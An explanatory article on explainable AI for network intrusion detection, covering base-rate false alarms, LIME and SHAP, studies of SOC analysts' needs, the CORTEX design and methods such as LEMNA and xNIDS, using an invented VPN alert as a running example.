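# Explainable AI for intrusion detection: evaluating explanations with users and against attackers

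## Intrusion alerts, the analysts who read them and the explanations they get

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that watches network traffic or computers and raises an alert when it finds signs of an attack. In many of these systems, a machine-learning model, the detector, labels each input malicious or benign. An analyst then has to decide whether the alert is real, often with little more than the label and a score. Explainable AI for intrusion detection aims to show the analyst why the detector raised the alert. Explanations are now fairly easy to produce but harder to judge, because one can sound plausible but misdescribe the detector, and an accurate one may slow the analyst down or reveal useful information to an attacker.

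*Explainable Intrusion Detection Systems (X-IDS)* (Neupane, Ables and colleagues, 2022) traces the term "intrusion detection" to a paper by James Anderson in the early 1980s, and the first working intrusion detection system (IDS) to Dorothy Denning a few years later. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), an IDS records events, notifies administrators and produces reports. An intrusion prevention system also tries to stop the attack, for instance by cutting the connection. Some products monitor a network, while others monitor the logs, processes and files of a single computer. None is completely accurate, and tuning one to miss fewer attacks usually causes more false alarms.

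Suppose that at 2:10 a.m. someone tries to log in to a company's virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted connection staff use to reach internal systems from outside, with a sales employee's account. Fourteen attempts fail within six minutes, and the fifteenth succeeds. Over the next 25 minutes, 3.8 gigabytes leave the company's file server through that session. The detector scores the session 0.94 out of 1, and the IDS raises an alert. Someone may have guessed the password and started copying files, or the employee may be abroad in another time zone, where they mistyped a newly changed password and are now downloading product videos before a meeting.

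### Signature rules and learned detectors

A signature is a pattern that corresponds to a known threat, and a signature-based IDS compares each event with a list of signatures. One of Scarfone and Mell's examples is an e-mail with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment called freepics.exe. If the attacker renames the file freepics2.exe, the signature no longer matches. A company could write a similar rule for its VPN that raises an alert after ten failed logins on one account within ten minutes. An analyst can see why that alert was raised by reading the rule, so no explanation method is needed.

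A learned detector takes its criteria from data. In anomaly detection, the system builds a profile of normal activity, such as the share of bandwidth that web traffic uses on a working day, and raises an alert on large departures from it. This can catch attacks nobody has described yet, but it can also flag harmless activity that did not occur during the training period, such as a monthly maintenance job that moves large files. The other common approach is to train a classifier on records that people have labelled. Mane and Rao (2021), in *Explaining Network Intrusion Detection System Using Explainable AI Framework*, trained a neural network on NSL-KDD, a widely used public collection of labelled connections. Their network has 122 inputs and hidden layers of 1,024, 768 and 512 units, which comes to about 1.3 million weights, and an analyst cannot tell from these why it raised an alert.

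The complaint predates deep learning, though. In 2007, Scarfone and Mell warned that analysts often struggle to tell why an anomaly alert fired, or to confirm that it is accurate, because so many events may have contributed to it.

### What a flow record holds

Network detectors often work on flow records. A flow is a set of packets that travel between the same two endpoints using the same protocol, and the record is a one-line summary of it. Cisco's NetFlow is the best-known format; Claise, Trammell and Aitken (2013), in *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol*, define an internet standard for sending such records. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey, lists eleven fields that one-directional flow datasets have in common. For the transfer in the VPN alert they might look like this:

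| Field | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Start time | 02:17:04 |
| Duration | 1,500 seconds |
| Source address | 10.0.4.12 (the file server) |
| Destination address | 10.8.0.37 (the VPN session) |
| Source port | 445 (file sharing) |
| Destination port | 51234 |
| Protocol | TCP |
| Type of service | 0 |
| Packets | 2.9 million |
| Bytes | 3.8 billion |
| TCP flags, combined | 27 |

Datasets that separate the two directions have fifteen fields, because they record the last four once for each direction. Each field, or a value computed from several fields, can serve as a feature, which is a number the detector takes as input.

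The table has no user name, file names or failed logins. The logins are in the VPN server's log, so a detector that scores the whole episode needs features that combine several sources. *Comparison of feature extraction tools for network traffic data* (2025) describes other drawbacks of working from flows. The limited data can make precise detection rules impossible, which lowers confidence in alerts and raises the number of false ones. A device may also send the record only after the connection has closed, when the 3.8 gigabytes have already left. But flows take few resources to collect and raise fewer privacy concerns, since they leave out the content people sent.

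### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a network carries one million flows a day and 100 of them are malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious flows and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the benign ones. Each day it produces 99 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones (0.1% of 999,900), so about 9% of its alerts are real.

In general, if $M$ stands for malicious and $A$ for an alert, Bayes' theorem gives

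$$P(M\mid A)=\frac{P(M)\,P(A\mid M)}{P(M)\,P(A\mid M)+P(\neg M)\,P(A\mid \neg M)}$$

The share of alerts that are real is low because the base rate $P(M)$, the share of inputs that are truly malicious, is only 0.0001 here. Catching every attack instead of 99% would barely increase the share of real alerts, but halving the false alarms would raise it to about 17%. For half of all alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to roughly one in 10,000.

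Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for a small installation with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion touching ten records. Even with a perfect detection rate, the false-alarm rate had to be as low as one in 100,000 for two thirds of alarms to be genuine. At one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms were genuine, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to react to them. Axelsson acknowledged that the frequencies were assumptions, but the conclusion holds even with quite large changes to them.

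Published test results make detectors look more precise than they would be on real networks, because test sets contain a far larger share of attacks. Mane and Rao's network reached an accuracy of 0.824, a precision of 0.964 (the share of its alarms that were right) and a recall of 0.713 (the share of attacks it caught). These figures imply that about 56% of the test records were attacks and that about 3.4% of the benign ones set off an alarm. On the network above, where one flow in 10,000 is malicious, the same detector's precision would drop from 96% to about 0.2%.

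An explanation method explains every alert, including the thousand false ones, and each explanation may sound reasonable. The analyst needs help telling the 99 real alerts from the false ones.

### The analysts

Those analysts usually work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and handles alerts. Security information and event management (SIEM) software gathers the logs and alerts in one place, and written procedures called playbooks set out what to do with each type of alert. Vielberth, Böhm and colleagues (2020) reviewed the academic literature on SOCs in *Security Operations Center* and found three tiers of analyst under a manager.

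Tier 1 does triage, the first quick judgement of whether an alert is real and how urgent it is. For the VPN alert, a Tier 1 analyst would check whether the employee is travelling and whether the outside address has a bad reputation, then close or escalate the alert. Tier 2, incident response, handles escalated cases. Its analysts would find out which files left the network and what else the account accessed, and would probably lock the account while they investigated. Tier 3 hunts for threats that triggered no alert. A threat hunter might search months of logs for other accounts with the same pattern and recommend changes to the detector. In a small SOC, one person may do all of this. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) puts the typical team at only two to ten people.

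All SOC analysts are short of time, especially those in Tier 1. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 3,832 alerts a day per SOC, of which analysts ignore 62%. Even the 1,099 alerts in the example would take about 92 working hours at five minutes each. Reading an explanation uses some of those five minutes, so the explanation has to be useful enough to justify the time.

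The term "false alert" is ambiguous. If the employee did mistype the password, the detector correctly flagged something unusual, and the IDS did what its owners wanted. Some researchers call such cases benign triggers and separate them from false positives, while others count the two together, so false-alarm figures from different studies may not be comparable. Analysts can also reach a correct verdict without finding the cause. Moosmann and colleagues tested twelve analysts, who judged 83% of cases correctly but gave the actual root cause in only 39% of their explanations.

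### One alert, explained in four ways

The examples below show what an analyst might read beside the VPN alert under each of the four main kinds of explanation. The alert and the numbers are invented.

| Kind | Text beside the alert |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Usual score 0.02. Failed logins before success (14): +0.41. Data sent (3.8 GB): +0.30. Address new to this account: +0.16. Hour (02:10): +0.09. Device name matches a company laptop: −0.04. Score 0.94. |
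| Counterfactual | With three failed logins and everything else unchanged, the score would have been 0.38, below the alert threshold of 0.5. |
| Rule | Ten or more failed logins in ten minutes, then a success, then more than 1 GB sent within the hour: malicious. |
| Written rationale | Repeated failures followed by a success from an unfamiliar address suggest a guessed password. The large transfer soon afterwards is consistent with data theft. Confirm with the account holder. |

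Feature attribution, the most common kind of explanation in this field, scores each input feature for its part in the detector's output. This gives the analyst a list of things to check, but the scores describe only the detector. If an employee logging in from abroad and a thief using that employee's password produce the same record, they get the same attribution. The analyst would need a travel booking or a phone call to tell them apart, and neither is among the features.

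A counterfactual explanation states what would have to differ in the input for the detector to decide otherwise. Mane and Rao generated one for a connection that their network had labelled normal. It raised three features from roughly zero (the duration to 0.02, a count of "hot" indicators to 0.12 and a rate of connection errors to 0.03), which changed the label to attack with a probability of 0.82. Every feature is scaled from 0 to 1, so an analyst would first have to convert the duration of 0.02 back into seconds. The new label also doesn't show that these changes would turn harmless traffic into a real attack.

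Rules are easy to read for people who already write signatures. They can be local, as in the Anchors method that Neupane and colleagues describe, which looks for conditions sufficient to fix the detector's output on inputs similar to the one being explained. They can also cover a whole dataset, like the five short rules that Mane and Rao fitted, one of which labels a connection an attack if it contains any wrong fragments. Together the five rules classified 79.5% of the test data correctly, close to the neural network's 82.4%. But the rule-learning algorithm used only the labelled data and not the network, so the rules are a separate detector, possibly a good one, and don't explain why the network flagged a particular connection.

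Written rationales are the newest kind of explanation and the easiest to believe. *eX-NIDS* (2025), a framework in which language models explain flagged flow records, includes a rationale that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote from a basic prompt. The rationale describes a source port of 57050 as unusual, although client programs routinely use ports in that range. It also describes a combined TCP flags value of 27 as a suspicious mixture that might point to a flood attack. However, the table in *Network Intrusion Datasets* defines this field as the sum of all flags that occurred at any point in the flow. A normal connection uses one flag to open, two to acknowledge and push data, and one to close, and their values add up to 27. The harmless-looking flags value in the VPN record above is also 27.

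GPT-4 dates from 2023, and today's much stronger models would probably get the flags right. But even a stronger model has no access to the detector's computation if it receives only the record and the verdict, so it can explain well why such traffic might be malicious without explaining why this detector classified it as malicious. Giving the model the feature attributions as well helps, but its text can then be no more faithful to the detector than the attributions are.

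### How LIME works

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME relies on the idea that a detector may be very complicated overall yet behave almost linearly near a single input. It only needs to be able to run the detector, not to access its internals.

1. Describe the alert as a row of switches, one for each feature. On means the feature keeps its actual value, and off means a typical value replaces it.
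2. Create many variants of the alert by turning switches off at random. One variant might keep the 14 failed logins and the new address but cut the 3.8 gigabytes to an everyday 40 megabytes.
3. Run the detector on every variant and note the score. For that one it might be 0.55.
4. Weight each variant by how close it is to the real alert. Ribeiro and colleagues use $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off.
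5. Fit a linear model to the weighted scores, allowing it only a handful of features, say five.
6. Show the coefficients of that linear model as the explanation.

LIME picks the simple model $g$ that minimises $\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$. Here $f$ is the detector, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ near the input $x$, $\pi_x$ weights points by their closeness to $x$, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity in $g$. In 2016, explaining one output of a 1,000-tree random forest using 5,000 variants of the input took under three seconds on a laptop, which is tolerable in triage. Explaining an image network's output took about ten minutes.

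Whoever sets up LIME makes several of the choices in that list, and the explanation depends on them. The width $\sigma$ determines what counts as nearby. The typical values determine what "off" means, and some combinations describe sessions that could never occur, such as one that moved 3.8 gigabytes in a second. Because the variants are random, a second run can give somewhat different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that if the detector is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation, though one can measure how well the fit matches the detector's scores.

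### How SHAP works

SHAP starts from a question in game theory: how should a group divide what it earned together? Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use the picture of a company whose profit $v(S)$ depends on which set $S$ of employees turns up for work. An employee's fair share is the profit they add on arrival, averaged over the groups they might join. For a detector the employees are features and $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are known. With $D$ as the set of all features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

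$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is what $i$ adds to the group $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all arrival orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

A simplified detector might use two features, the number of failed logins (A) and the amount of data sent (B). Its score is $v(\text{none})=0.1$ when neither is known, $v(A)=0.5$ when only A is known, $v(B)=0.3$ when only B is known, and $v(A,B)=0.9$ when both are known. The features can become known in two orders, so each order gets a weight of one half.

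$$\phi_A=\tfrac12(0.5-0.1)+\tfrac12(0.9-0.3)=\tfrac12(0.4)+\tfrac12(0.6)=0.5$$

$$\phi_B=\tfrac12(0.3-0.1)+\tfrac12(0.9-0.5)=\tfrac12(0.2)+\tfrac12(0.4)=0.3$$

The two scores add up to 0.8, the difference between 0.1 and 0.9. The features would have added 0.4 and 0.2 on their own. The remaining 0.2 arises only because the failed logins and the transfer occur together, and the formula splits it evenly between them. That combination is the part of the alert that matters to an analyst, but the two scores do not show it.

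Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave SHAP its name and its main selling point, a uniqueness theorem. Among explanations that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the scores sum to the detector's output (local accuracy), an absent feature gets zero (missingness), and a feature's score never falls if the detector changes to rely on it as much or more (consistency). LIME also adds up scores, but the weights it usually gives to variants of the input violate at least one of these conditions. Lundberg and Lee showed that the same regression can estimate Shapley values if the weights are changed, and called this version Kernel SHAP. LIME gives more weight to variants close to the real input, while Kernel SHAP gives more to those that keep nearly all the features or nearly none. With five features, a variant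 that keeps one or four gets three times the weight of a variant that keeps two or three.

The theorem guarantees less than people tend to assume. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses, it holds only once someone has fixed $v$, which requires deciding what it means for a feature to be absent. The simplest option is to substitute a baseline value. Chen and colleagues show how arbitrary that can be with a linear model that includes a person's gender. With zero as the baseline, being male scores 0 if the data code men as 0 and −10 if they code men as 1, even though the model and the person are the same. In the VPN alert, 3.8 gigabytes is enormous compared with the company's average session but unremarkable compared with a video editor's past sessions. Both baselines give correct Shapley values, but the values answer different questions.

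Another option is to average the detector's output over values drawn from real data. If the values are drawn without regard to the known features, the method may run the detector on impossible records, such as one with billions of bytes in a dozen packets. If they are drawn to preserve the correlations between features, the method gives credit to features the detector never uses. For example, an unused packet count gets part of the score because it rises with the byte count. Either option is acceptable, but readers need to know which one was used, so "we used SHAP" is not enough detail.

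The other complication is the amount of computation. An exact calculation needs $v(S)$ for every subset, which is 32,768 subsets for 15 features and more than $10^{36}$ for Mane and Rao's 122, so practical tools take samples or exploit the structure of particular model types. SHAP queries the one detector in use, because that is the detector it is meant to explain. Mane and Rao write that SHAP trains a separate model for each subset, but that describes an older technique, Shapley regression values.

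### Three goals that pull against each other

A SOC that shows explanations wants to catch attacks, keep the explanations usable under time pressure, and give attackers nothing useful. These goals conflict. A more sensitive detector catches more attacks but leaves analysts less time per alert. A short rule set is quick to read, but in Mane and Rao's test it lowered accuracy by about three percentage points. The full attribution, with its baseline and correlated features, may suit a threat hunter during the day but be far too much for a Tier 1 analyst on the night shift.

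Scarfone and Mell note that attackers often target the IDS itself, partly for the sensitive information it holds. Explanations are a new kind of sensitive information. An analyst can absorb the counterfactual in the table in a few seconds, but an attacker could also learn from it that three failed logins would have kept this session below the threshold. That would help with evasion, which means changing malicious input so that the detector labels it benign while the attack still works. Removing the number would make the counterfactual less useful to the attacker, but also to the Tier 2 analyst trying to work out how close the decision was.

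## Finding out what analysts need from an explanation

SHAP and LIME can produce an explanation for any alert, so a team can build the display first and ask analysts about it later. Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues (2022) describe a deployment that went roughly this way in *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*. They added SHAP explanations to a malicious-file detector that a team of eleven analysts already relied on, assuming the explanations would help with triage. Over the next 43 days, the analysts promoted eight of the detector's alerts to full events and opened the explanation for two of them. They had opened an older explanation display about as often, for two of nine events.

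The analysts made their decisions in an incident-tracking program that already held most of the information they used, but the explanation was in a different program, behind a menu they had to expand. Nyre-Yu and colleagues concluded that their starting assumption was false, because working out why one of several detectors fired is not necessarily an efficient way to triage. They probably could have learned this before writing any code by watching the team work for a few days.

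### What interviews, surveys and observation can tell

Interviews are good for finding things the researcher had not thought of, but worse for predicting behaviour, because people describe a typical day from memory and tend to be polite about tools they have never used. Surveys reach more people, but they cover only the questions the researcher thought to ask, and respondents may understand the wording differently.

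*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) shows how much wording can matter. Of the 20 SOC practitioners surveyed, 14 agreed that their monitoring tools frequently produce false positives. A few years earlier, Kokulu and colleagues had reported that SOC staff did not consider false positives a major issue. To find out why the answers differed, Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed 21 people at seven SOCs, mostly in the UK, for about an hour each. One lead analyst put the share of false positives at 99%, though this was an impression and not a count of alarms. The interviews suggested that most of these false positives were benign triggers, such as an alert about outdated Java at a company that knows it runs outdated Java. A survey would have recorded the 99% figure but missed this distinction.

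How researchers reach interviewees also matters. Alahmadi and colleagues went through senior managers, who passed on the survey and helped arrange the interviews, and they interviewed several staff from one SOC together. Researchers often have no other way to reach analysts, but an analyst whose colleagues are listening may not admit to closing alerts unread.

Watching analysts work avoids some of these problems. In *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools*, Oesch, Bridges and colleagues (2020) observed six US Navy analysts using two tools on a simulated network of about 1,000 addresses. One was a commercial detector of malicious files, and the other was Situ, a government tool that scores network activity by how unusual it is. A team attacked the network for 75 minutes per tool while each analyst said aloud what they were trying to do and a researcher beside them took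 notes. The analysts completed a questionnaire after each test and joined a focus group the next day.

Some of the analysts misunderstood how the tools produced their scores, and distrusted or misused them as a result. Interviews alone could easily have missed this, since people do not report misunderstandings they are unaware of.

The study's results are uncertain because it had only six analysts. On a standard usability questionnaire, where 68 out of 100 is about average, they gave Situ 65.4 and the commercial tool 56.7. Oesch and colleagues recalculated each average six times, leaving out a different analyst each time, and took the similar results (62.0 to 71.5 for Situ) as a sign that more analysts would not have changed much. But the individual scores, which can be calculated from those averages, range from 35 to 82.5 for Situ and from 22.5 to 90 for the commercial tool. With scores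 that varied this much, another six analysts could well have reversed the ranking. The researchers also found no correlation between the analysts' experience or education and their performance. In a sample of six, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so they could have missed a fairly strong one.

Logs record analysts' behaviour without interrupting them, which is an advantage in a SOC. When Nyre-Yu and colleagues sent their eleven analysts a questionnaire, only one replied. But logs do not show why analysts leave explanations unused. Some analysts said they had not used them because they missed the training day, which logs alone would not distinguish from not wanting them. The analysis also covers only the 17 alerts, out of 2,834, that analysts promoted before and after the change. It does not show how often analysts consulted an explanation before dismissing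 an alert, even though wrongly dismissing one would let an attacker through.

According to Oesch and colleagues, Sundaramurthy and colleagues spent three and a half years studying four SOCs and concluded that a new tool enters the workflow only if it meets both the stated and unstated requirements of analysts and managers. An easier way to get past stock answers is to give participants tasks. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) combined interviews of 25 practitioners with brainstorming and visualisation tasks to help them put abstract ideas into words.

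### Context and next steps before feature scores

In the interview studies, analysts repeatedly ask for facts about their own organisation that would confirm an alert or give it a harmless explanation. One participant told Alahmadi and colleagues about investigating heavy traffic from a customer to another company, then learning that the customer had recently bought that company. Another was caught out when a customer's network went quiet on a Friday because the customer was in a country with different working days. A third saw a large number of unfamiliar network messages, which came from a new security tool that nobody had told the SOC about. These facts, like the employee's travel booking in the VPN example, are not among the features that an attribution scores.

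Alahmadi and colleagues condense their findings into five properties, abbreviated as REACT. An alarm should be reliable, explainable, analytical (it supports the analyst's own reasoning), contextual and transferable (it adapts to each organisation's network). They apply these properties to machine learning, but only two of the 20 people they surveyed used machine-learning tools. Most of the complaints about unexplained alarms concerned commercial products whose vendors keep their signatures secret, so analysts can't read them to see why an alarm was raised.

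Even a rule that analysts can read can be hard to understand if somebody else wrote it. In *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2023), a manager said that analysts who don't understand an alert look for whoever wrote the signature. The researchers interviewed 18 practitioners online for about an hour each and showed them four sample explanations: the most important features, the model's confidence, similar past cases, and the history of the file or address. Between 14 and 16 of the 18 thought each one would help, while two thought none of them would meet their needs.

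Participants' reasons for wanting explanations are more useful than those totals. Ten wanted to check whether the model was right, and nine wanted to understand the attack. Several would have used the confidence figure to check the model, but nobody mentioned using it to understand the attack. In the VPN alert, the score of 0.94 may help an analyst decide which alert to open first, but it doesn't show whether someone guessed a password. Participants also disagreed about how to use such numbers. One manager liked the idea of a policy that sends everything below 70% to manual investigation, while a researcher said that a figure of 72% makes security people nervous.

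Rastogi and colleagues asked about explanations more directly. They surveyed 248 SOC professionals, recruited through forums, contacts and referrals, and showed them screenshots of dashboards with feature attributions, confidence scores and attack timelines. They then interviewed 24 analysts, some of whom also judged explanations written by a language model. The interviewees looked first at a short summary, the next step to take, and indicators of compromise, which are traces such as a domain already known to be malicious. "During triage, I ignore lengthy explanations," one said. Interviewees rarely mentioned using graphs of feature contributions or uncertainty figures in live work.

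Analysts also wanted context for the numbers they saw, such as the logs or past incidents behind a confidence of 92%. They wanted related alerts to be explained together, for instance a phishing e-mail and a later attempt to gain administrator rights, whereas most explanation methods treat each alert separately. Rastogi and colleagues support these findings with interview quotations but give no survey percentages for them, so the 248 responses are weaker evidence than a sample of that size could provide.

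Advice on next steps is the most popular request and probably the riskiest to grant. One manager interviewed by Mink and colleagues wanted to know which addresses and ports to block, but warned that a wrong instruction can do more harm than a vague explanation. Another saw little use for such advice because the SOC's playbooks already contained approved actions. If the VPN alert came with advice to lock the account, but the employee really was abroad and about to give a presentation, following it would disrupt legitimate work without stopping an attack.

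### Do analysts want the model explained at all?

Studies disagree about what analysts need from an explanation. For *Towards XAI in the SOC*, Eriksson and Grov (2022) interviewed ten people with direct or supporting roles in one enterprise's SOC. They showed participants two alerts about a port scan, in which someone probes a computer to see which services it offers. The first came from a signature that fires when one address sends more than 50 connection requests within a second. The second came from a neural network, and participants saw it without an explanation, with a LIME explanation and with a SHAP explanation. The SHAP explanation listed the three highest-scoring features: an IPv6 protocol value, a time-to-live of 254 and a TCP window of zero.

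Anyone who works in a SOC can recognise a scan from the first description, but the second needs some interpretation. The participants thought neither alert was quicker to analyse, though nobody timed them, and they thought the machine-learning alert required more knowledge. Many still wanted more detail about the model, including how it works overall and not just why it flagged this connection. This surprised Eriksson and Grov, who had considered such information useful only to data scientists and had planned to hide it. One participant liked that LIME and SHAP highlighted values they would never have thought of checking.

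The 24 participants in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) also showed interest in the model's logic. They praised counterfactuals as a way to check the model's reasoning against their own, and several hesitated to trust written rationales. The analysts whom Rastogi and colleagues interviewed mostly wanted to skip explanations of the model's logic during triage, and those whom Nyre-Yu and colleagues monitored rarely opened them.

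The studies disagree partly because their participants differed. Only two of the 18 people in the study by Mink and colleagues were security analysts. Seven were managers, and the rest were engineers, developers, researchers and a penetration tester, so the group's enthusiasm is weak evidence of what Tier 1 analysts want. Most participants in the study by Eriksson and Grov had a master's degree, while half of the Navy analysts had no education beyond high school. Nyre-Yu and colleagues looked for people who did want their tool, and found the three who maintained and supported the detectors. These maintainers need to find wrong predictions and decide which cases to add to the training data, and knowing what the model relied on helps with both.

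The setting differs too. An analyst discussing a single alert in a meeting room has time to be curious about the model, but may no longer be curious by the fortieth alert of a shift.

Understanding how a model produces its scores may also be a separate need from having each alert explained. The Navy analysts wanted to know how the scores came about, and Oesch and colleagues recommended short pop-up explanations with links to further reading. An analyst could learn this once, in training or from a page of documentation, and then manage without a SHAP chart beside every alert. This would fit both the people who asked for more detail about the model and the people who ignored it at work, but none of these studies tested the idea.

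### Accepting a less accurate detector

Rastogi and colleagues also report that participants were willing to accept less accurate output if its explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. Eriksson and Grov argue that a detector with more false alarms can be the better choice if its alerts are easier to understand and analyse. Suppose one detector raises 1,000 false alarms a day and each takes five minutes to dismiss, or about 83 hours of work in total. Another raises 1,500, but clear explanations cut the time to two minutes each, or 50 hours in total. A SOC could reasonably prefer the second, provided it catches as many attacks and the analysts still recognise the real ones.

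Because of that proviso, the finding is also a warning. An explanation can be relevant and mention real evidence while the verdict is wrong. The written rationale for the VPN alert, which describes a guessed password and data theft, would read just as well if the employee were in a hotel downloading product videos. Suppose one detector is right in 90 of 100 verdicts, and another is right in 70 but gives better reasons. Analysts who accept every verdict from the second will make 30 mistakes instead of 10, and may feel better informed. This is overreliance, and a vendor could increase it just by improving the prose. An engineer raised the same worry with Mink and colleagues, saying that a wrong explanation might lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm.

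There is little evidence for the finding. Rastogi and colleagues illustrate it with one analyst, who thought that extra information with an accuracy of 60% would still save time in about 60% of cases, and that experience would teach people when to believe it. That remark concerns the extra information, not the detector's verdict. Experience can also teach this only if analysts find out when they were wrong, and they may not discover a missed attack for months, if ever. The practitioners in the study by Mink and colleagues sounded much less forgiving and described false alarms as a reason to discard a tool. Experiments are needed to show what people do when a convincing explanation accompanies a wrong verdict.

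### CORTEX and the trust-explainability curve

Analysts' preferences also varied by tier. The nine Tier 1 analysts whom Rastogi and colleagues interviewed favoured short summaries, matched indicators and a recommended action. The eleven in Tier 2 preferred an account that linked alerts across systems, while the four in Tier 3 wanted to see the model's internals, its uncertainty and its behaviour over time. Several people with more than three years in a SOC had little use for step-by-step guidance but thought it would help newcomers.

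CORTEX, short for contextual role and trust aware explanation, is the design that Rastogi and colleagues derive from this. One component keeps track of each analyst's tier and access rights, which can also serve as a protection. A second gathers context, such as past incidents and reports about known attackers. A third assembles the explanation, shorter for an urgent alert and longer for a later investigation, and a fourth adjusts it according to which panels the analyst tends to open. For a phishing e-mail to a finance department, the three tiers would see something like this:

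| Tier | What CORTEX would show |
|---|---|
| 1 | Targeted phishing, threat score 91 out of 100. The sender's domain is known to be malicious. Isolate the device. |
| 2 | A timeline (e-mail received 08:32, opened 08:34, macro run 08:35), the device's owner (the finance team lead) and the reasons for the detection. |
| 3 | Feature attributions, the type of model and its training data, and the matching entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. |

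The design is plausible, and showing detail on request is a well-tried principle for interfaces. The argument for adjusting the amount of detail so carefully rests on what Rastogi and colleagues call the trust-explainability curve. According to this curve, analysts distrust an alert with no explanation, trust it more as the explanation grows, and trust it less once there is too much detail. The curve peaks at a different level of detail for each role.

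The curve comes from the interviews. The researchers split the transcripts into statements, coded each one for the complexity of the explanation it discussed and the trust it expressed, and averaged the trust scores for low, medium and high complexity. They did not measure trust while analysts worked with explanations of different lengths.

They published 20 of these coded rows, from ten analysts, and the rows do not show the peak. The four low-complexity rows average 4.75 out of 10, the ten medium ones 6.5 and the six high ones about 8.3, so trust rises all the way. Rastogi and colleagues note that they left some data out for lack of space, and the decline may be in there. (Their description of the method also gives a scale of 1 to 5, where the table has scores out of 10.)

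The coding is also a problem, because several of the high-complexity rows quote analysts praising the immediate action steps or the indicators of compromise, the short, practical items that Tier 1 asked for. Those rows may show that analysts trust useful content, whatever its length. Other interviewees complained about too much detail, so overload is probably real, but a designer can't tell from the published scores where it begins.

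The survey and interviews also don't test whether CORTEX improves analysts' decisions. Rastogi and colleagues report some results from a simulated SOC, where analysts triaged ten alerts using either basic explanations or CORTEX's. The average triage time was 4.1 minutes with the basic explanations and 3.3 with CORTEX's. But they don't say how many analysts took part or how often the analysts judged the alerts correctly. Until someone reports such a comparison in full, CORTEX is best read as a well-informed proposal.

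### A short procedure

A team can do most of the groundwork in a week or two, before it picks an explanation method. The steps below use the VPN alert as an example.

1. List the roles. Include the people who maintain the detector as well as the three tiers. Where one person does several jobs, record the tasks and ignore the titles.
2. Write down the decision each role has to make, with its options. Tier 1 closes the alert or escalates it. Tier 2 locks the account or leaves it open during the investigation. The maintainer adds the case to the training data or leaves it out. If an explanation could not change anybody's choice, there is no reason to build it.
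3. Measure the time available. Ticket records and a busy shift spent beside the analysts give a better figure than asking them.
4. Note the evidence they already have. For the VPN alert this might be the address's reputation, the employee's earlier logins and a travel calendar. Record what they open, in what order, and what they look for without finding it.
5. Phrase the question the explanation must answer, one for each role. For Tier 1 it may be "Does this employee have a reason to log in from there tonight?", for Tier 2 "Which files left, and has this account copied them before?", and for the maintainer "Did the detector react to the failed logins or mostly to the hour?"

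Only the maintainer's question is about the detector, and a feature attribution could help answer it. The Tier 1 analyst needs the travel calendar and the Tier 2 analyst needs a log search, so a link to the right record may help them more. The team can test this with little effort by answering the questions by hand for a dozen old alerts, including some false ones, and watching whether the analysts use the answers.

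## Choosing an explanation method and checking it before anyone uses it

The person who maintains the VPN detector wants to know whether it reacted to the failed logins or mostly to the hour. SHAP may rank the logins first while LIME ranks the hour first, and neither chart shows which is right. Such disagreements are common. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) applied six explanation methods to four security models and compared the features each method ranked highest. For one model, which looks for vulnerabilities in source code, every method gave a different top ten.

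A team therefore has to choose an explanation method and then check it on its own detector. Most of the checks need only the detector and some old alerts, so the team can finish them before involving any analysts.

### Methods for security data and for neural networks

LIME fits one linear model near the alert and treats the features as independent. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, argued that security data often break both assumptions. A byte of program code means little without the bytes around it, and a detector's score can bend sharply even close to the input. LEMNA also switches features off at random and records the scores, but it fits a weighted mixture of $K$ linear models to them:

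$$y=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(\beta_k x+\epsilon_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{j=2}^{M}\lvert\beta_{kj}-\beta_{k(j-1)}\rvert\le S$$

The explanation comes from whichever of the $K$ models fits best around the alert. The condition on the right limits how much the weights of neighbouring features can differ. When $S$ is small, neighbours get almost the same weight, so LEMNA tends to pick out whole runs of bytes.

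That helps with program code but much less with flow records, whose columns are in an arbitrary order. Guo and colleagues set $S$ to 0.0001 for program code and to 10,000 for features of PDF files, where the higher value effectively removes the limit.

xNIDS, which Wei, Li and colleagues presented in 2023, is meant for network detectors. Many of these judge traffic partly by what came before it, so xNIDS also samples around the earlier inputs, and it takes account of how the features of structured traffic data depend on each other. It then turns the explanation into a defence rule. This makes faithfulness more important, because a rule based on the wrong feature could block legitimate traffic.

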